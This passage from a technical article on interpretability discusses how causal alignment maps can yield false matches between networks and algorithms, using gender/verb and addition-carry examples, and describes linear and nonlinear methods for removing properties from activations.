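Geiger and colleagues use the example to ask whether such a circuit implements the algorithm. An experiment at this layer can't answer that, because (*a*, *r*) and (*a*, *b*) describe the same activations and predict the same outputs under every intervention. A rule that allows only linear maps would select *a* and *r*, but that rule is an assumption the researcher brings to the experiment. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not by itself show where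 the network represents each variable.

The circuit may also explain why rotations did worse in the third layer of the small MLP. Once a network has computed its answer, changing the result for one pair requires changing the answer too, and whether the answer should become "yes" or "no" depends on the other pair. A nonlinear map can take this into account, but a rotation can't if the layer stores only *a* and *r*.

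### Linear maps can connect unrelated directions

Even a linear alignment map can produce a false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a deliberately absurd grammar rule, in which a man takes a singular verb and a woman takes a plural one ("the man is" but "the woman are"). No competent language model follows this rule. But a model does represent the subject's gender, and it has some direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, so an alignment map can connect the two.

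Suppose that the activations have two numbers. The first is −1 for a male subject and 1 for a female one. The second is negative if the model is going to choose a singular verb and positive if it is going to choose a plural. A sentence about a man then has the vector (−1, −1), and one about a woman has (1, −1), since both subjects are singular. A linear map can read the variable from the first number and write any change to it along the direction (1, 1). Swapping the woman's gender into the sentence about the man raises the variable by 2, which gives

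(−1, −1) + 2 · (1, 1) = (1, 1)

The second number is now positive, so the model outputs a plural verb. The swap has the effect the false rule predicts, although gender doesn't affect the verb when the model runs normally.

A rotation is more limited because it has to read and write along the same direction. The best compromise in this example is the diagonal, which moves the vector only to (0, 0), on the border between singular and plural. Similarly, in the experiment on Pythia-1B, rotations had some effect on the verb, while a rotation followed by an unrestricted linear map on just two of the coordinates had a strong effect. *Parasite Features* proves that rotations can also produce such false matches, under stricter conditions.

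The same paper applies the method to a variable that researchers had thought plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store that 7 + 4 carries a one. If it does, replacing this with "no carry" from another sum should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible linear map seemed to find it.

To check the result, the researchers moved activations to many points in the plane that the map had found and recorded how the answers changed. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by 10. In a control experiment on subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated the inputs also changed the verb. The researchers could also connect the carry to changes other than 10, which would make no sense if they had found the network's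 own carry variable. These results are good evidence of a false match, although the researchers admit that it is hard to define when two directions in a network are independent.

Both kinds of false match arise because the alignment map learns from the answers the researcher wants to see. This objection applies less to the successful edits to the Othello board, because the probes used for them were trained only to predict the board, not which moves should follow an edit. Training the map on labels alone and testing it on outputs is therefore a stricter test, though it still can't distinguish a nonlinear code from several linear properties that the probe combines.

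### Removing a property

A successful swap shows that changing something in the activations is enough to change the output. Removing the property tests whether the network needs it. *Parasite Features* reports such a test for the carry. Deleting the two dimensions that the paper's map had found at layer 20 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The mapped dimensions may have mattered slightly, but the model could add without them.

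A small effect like this doesn't prove that the network never used the information. Later components can sometimes compensate for the removal, as the researchers note. In a transformer, later components may also retrieve the information from earlier positions, as happened when Li and colleagues edited the network's representation of the Othello board at only one layer.

Most methods for removing a property prevent linear probes from detecting it. Harding describes one, iterative null space projection, in which the researcher trains a linear probe, deletes from every activation vector the directions the probe uses, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, removes the information linear probes can detect in a single step. It makes the average activation vector the same for every value of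 the property while changing the activations as little as possible. Once the averages are equal, no linear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy than one that ignores the activations.

A nonlinear probe can still find the property when the averages are equal. Harding reports that, in the original work on iterative null space projection, a nonlinear probe trained after a property was removed in this way could still recover it. If the network's behaviour also stays the same after the removal, the network may be using the remaining nonlinear information. But it may equally have no use for the property, or be getting it from elsewhere.

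Linear removal cannot test whether a network uses a feature that only a nonlinear probe can detect. Take the XOR of two stored numbers, each 0 or 1. If all four combinations are equally common, the average vector is the same whether the XOR is true or false. A method that equalises the averages therefore leaves the activations unchanged, and the network will behave exactly as before whether or not it uses the XOR.

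Nonlinear removal would have to make the property unreadable for MLP probes as well. Removing an XOR this way also destroys other information, because a probe can compute the XOR as long as both stored numbers are readable. Setting the first number to ½ on every input removes the XOR, but it removes the first number too. If the network's performance then falls, it may have relied on the XOR or only on the first number.

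Linear removal can also cause unintended damage. If the weight vectors of two probes are 60 degrees apart and the activations vary equally in all directions, deleting the direction that one probe reads removes a quarter of the variance in the other's score. Such overlaps are unavoidable when a network stores more properties than it has dimensions. Harding suggests training probes for the other properties that might matter and checking that their predictions stay nearly the same. One could also build this check into the search for an edit, by adjusting the activations to reduce

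loss for the target property + *λ* · (change in the other probes' predictions)

where *λ* determines how much weight the other properties get. To remove the target property instead of changing it, the researcher would aim for equal probabilities for all its values. This may work well for two properties with slightly overlapping directions. For an XOR the two terms conflict, since any edit that hides it from an MLP probe must also change the prediction for at least one of the stored numbers.

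Random edits of the same size are another useful control because they show how much damage to expect from any disturbance, but they can't identify which of the properties affected by a targeted edit caused its effect.

If a researcher knows which two properties make up the XOR, flipping them is more informative than removing them. If later layers use only the XOR, flipping either property should have the same effect on the output, and flipping both should have no effect. If later layers use the two properties for separate purposes, flipping both should usually change the output. Linear edits are enough, since each property has its own direction. But a researcher can't tell from an MLP probe's accuracy what the two properties are, and in the Othello network Nanda found them only by looking at individual neurons.
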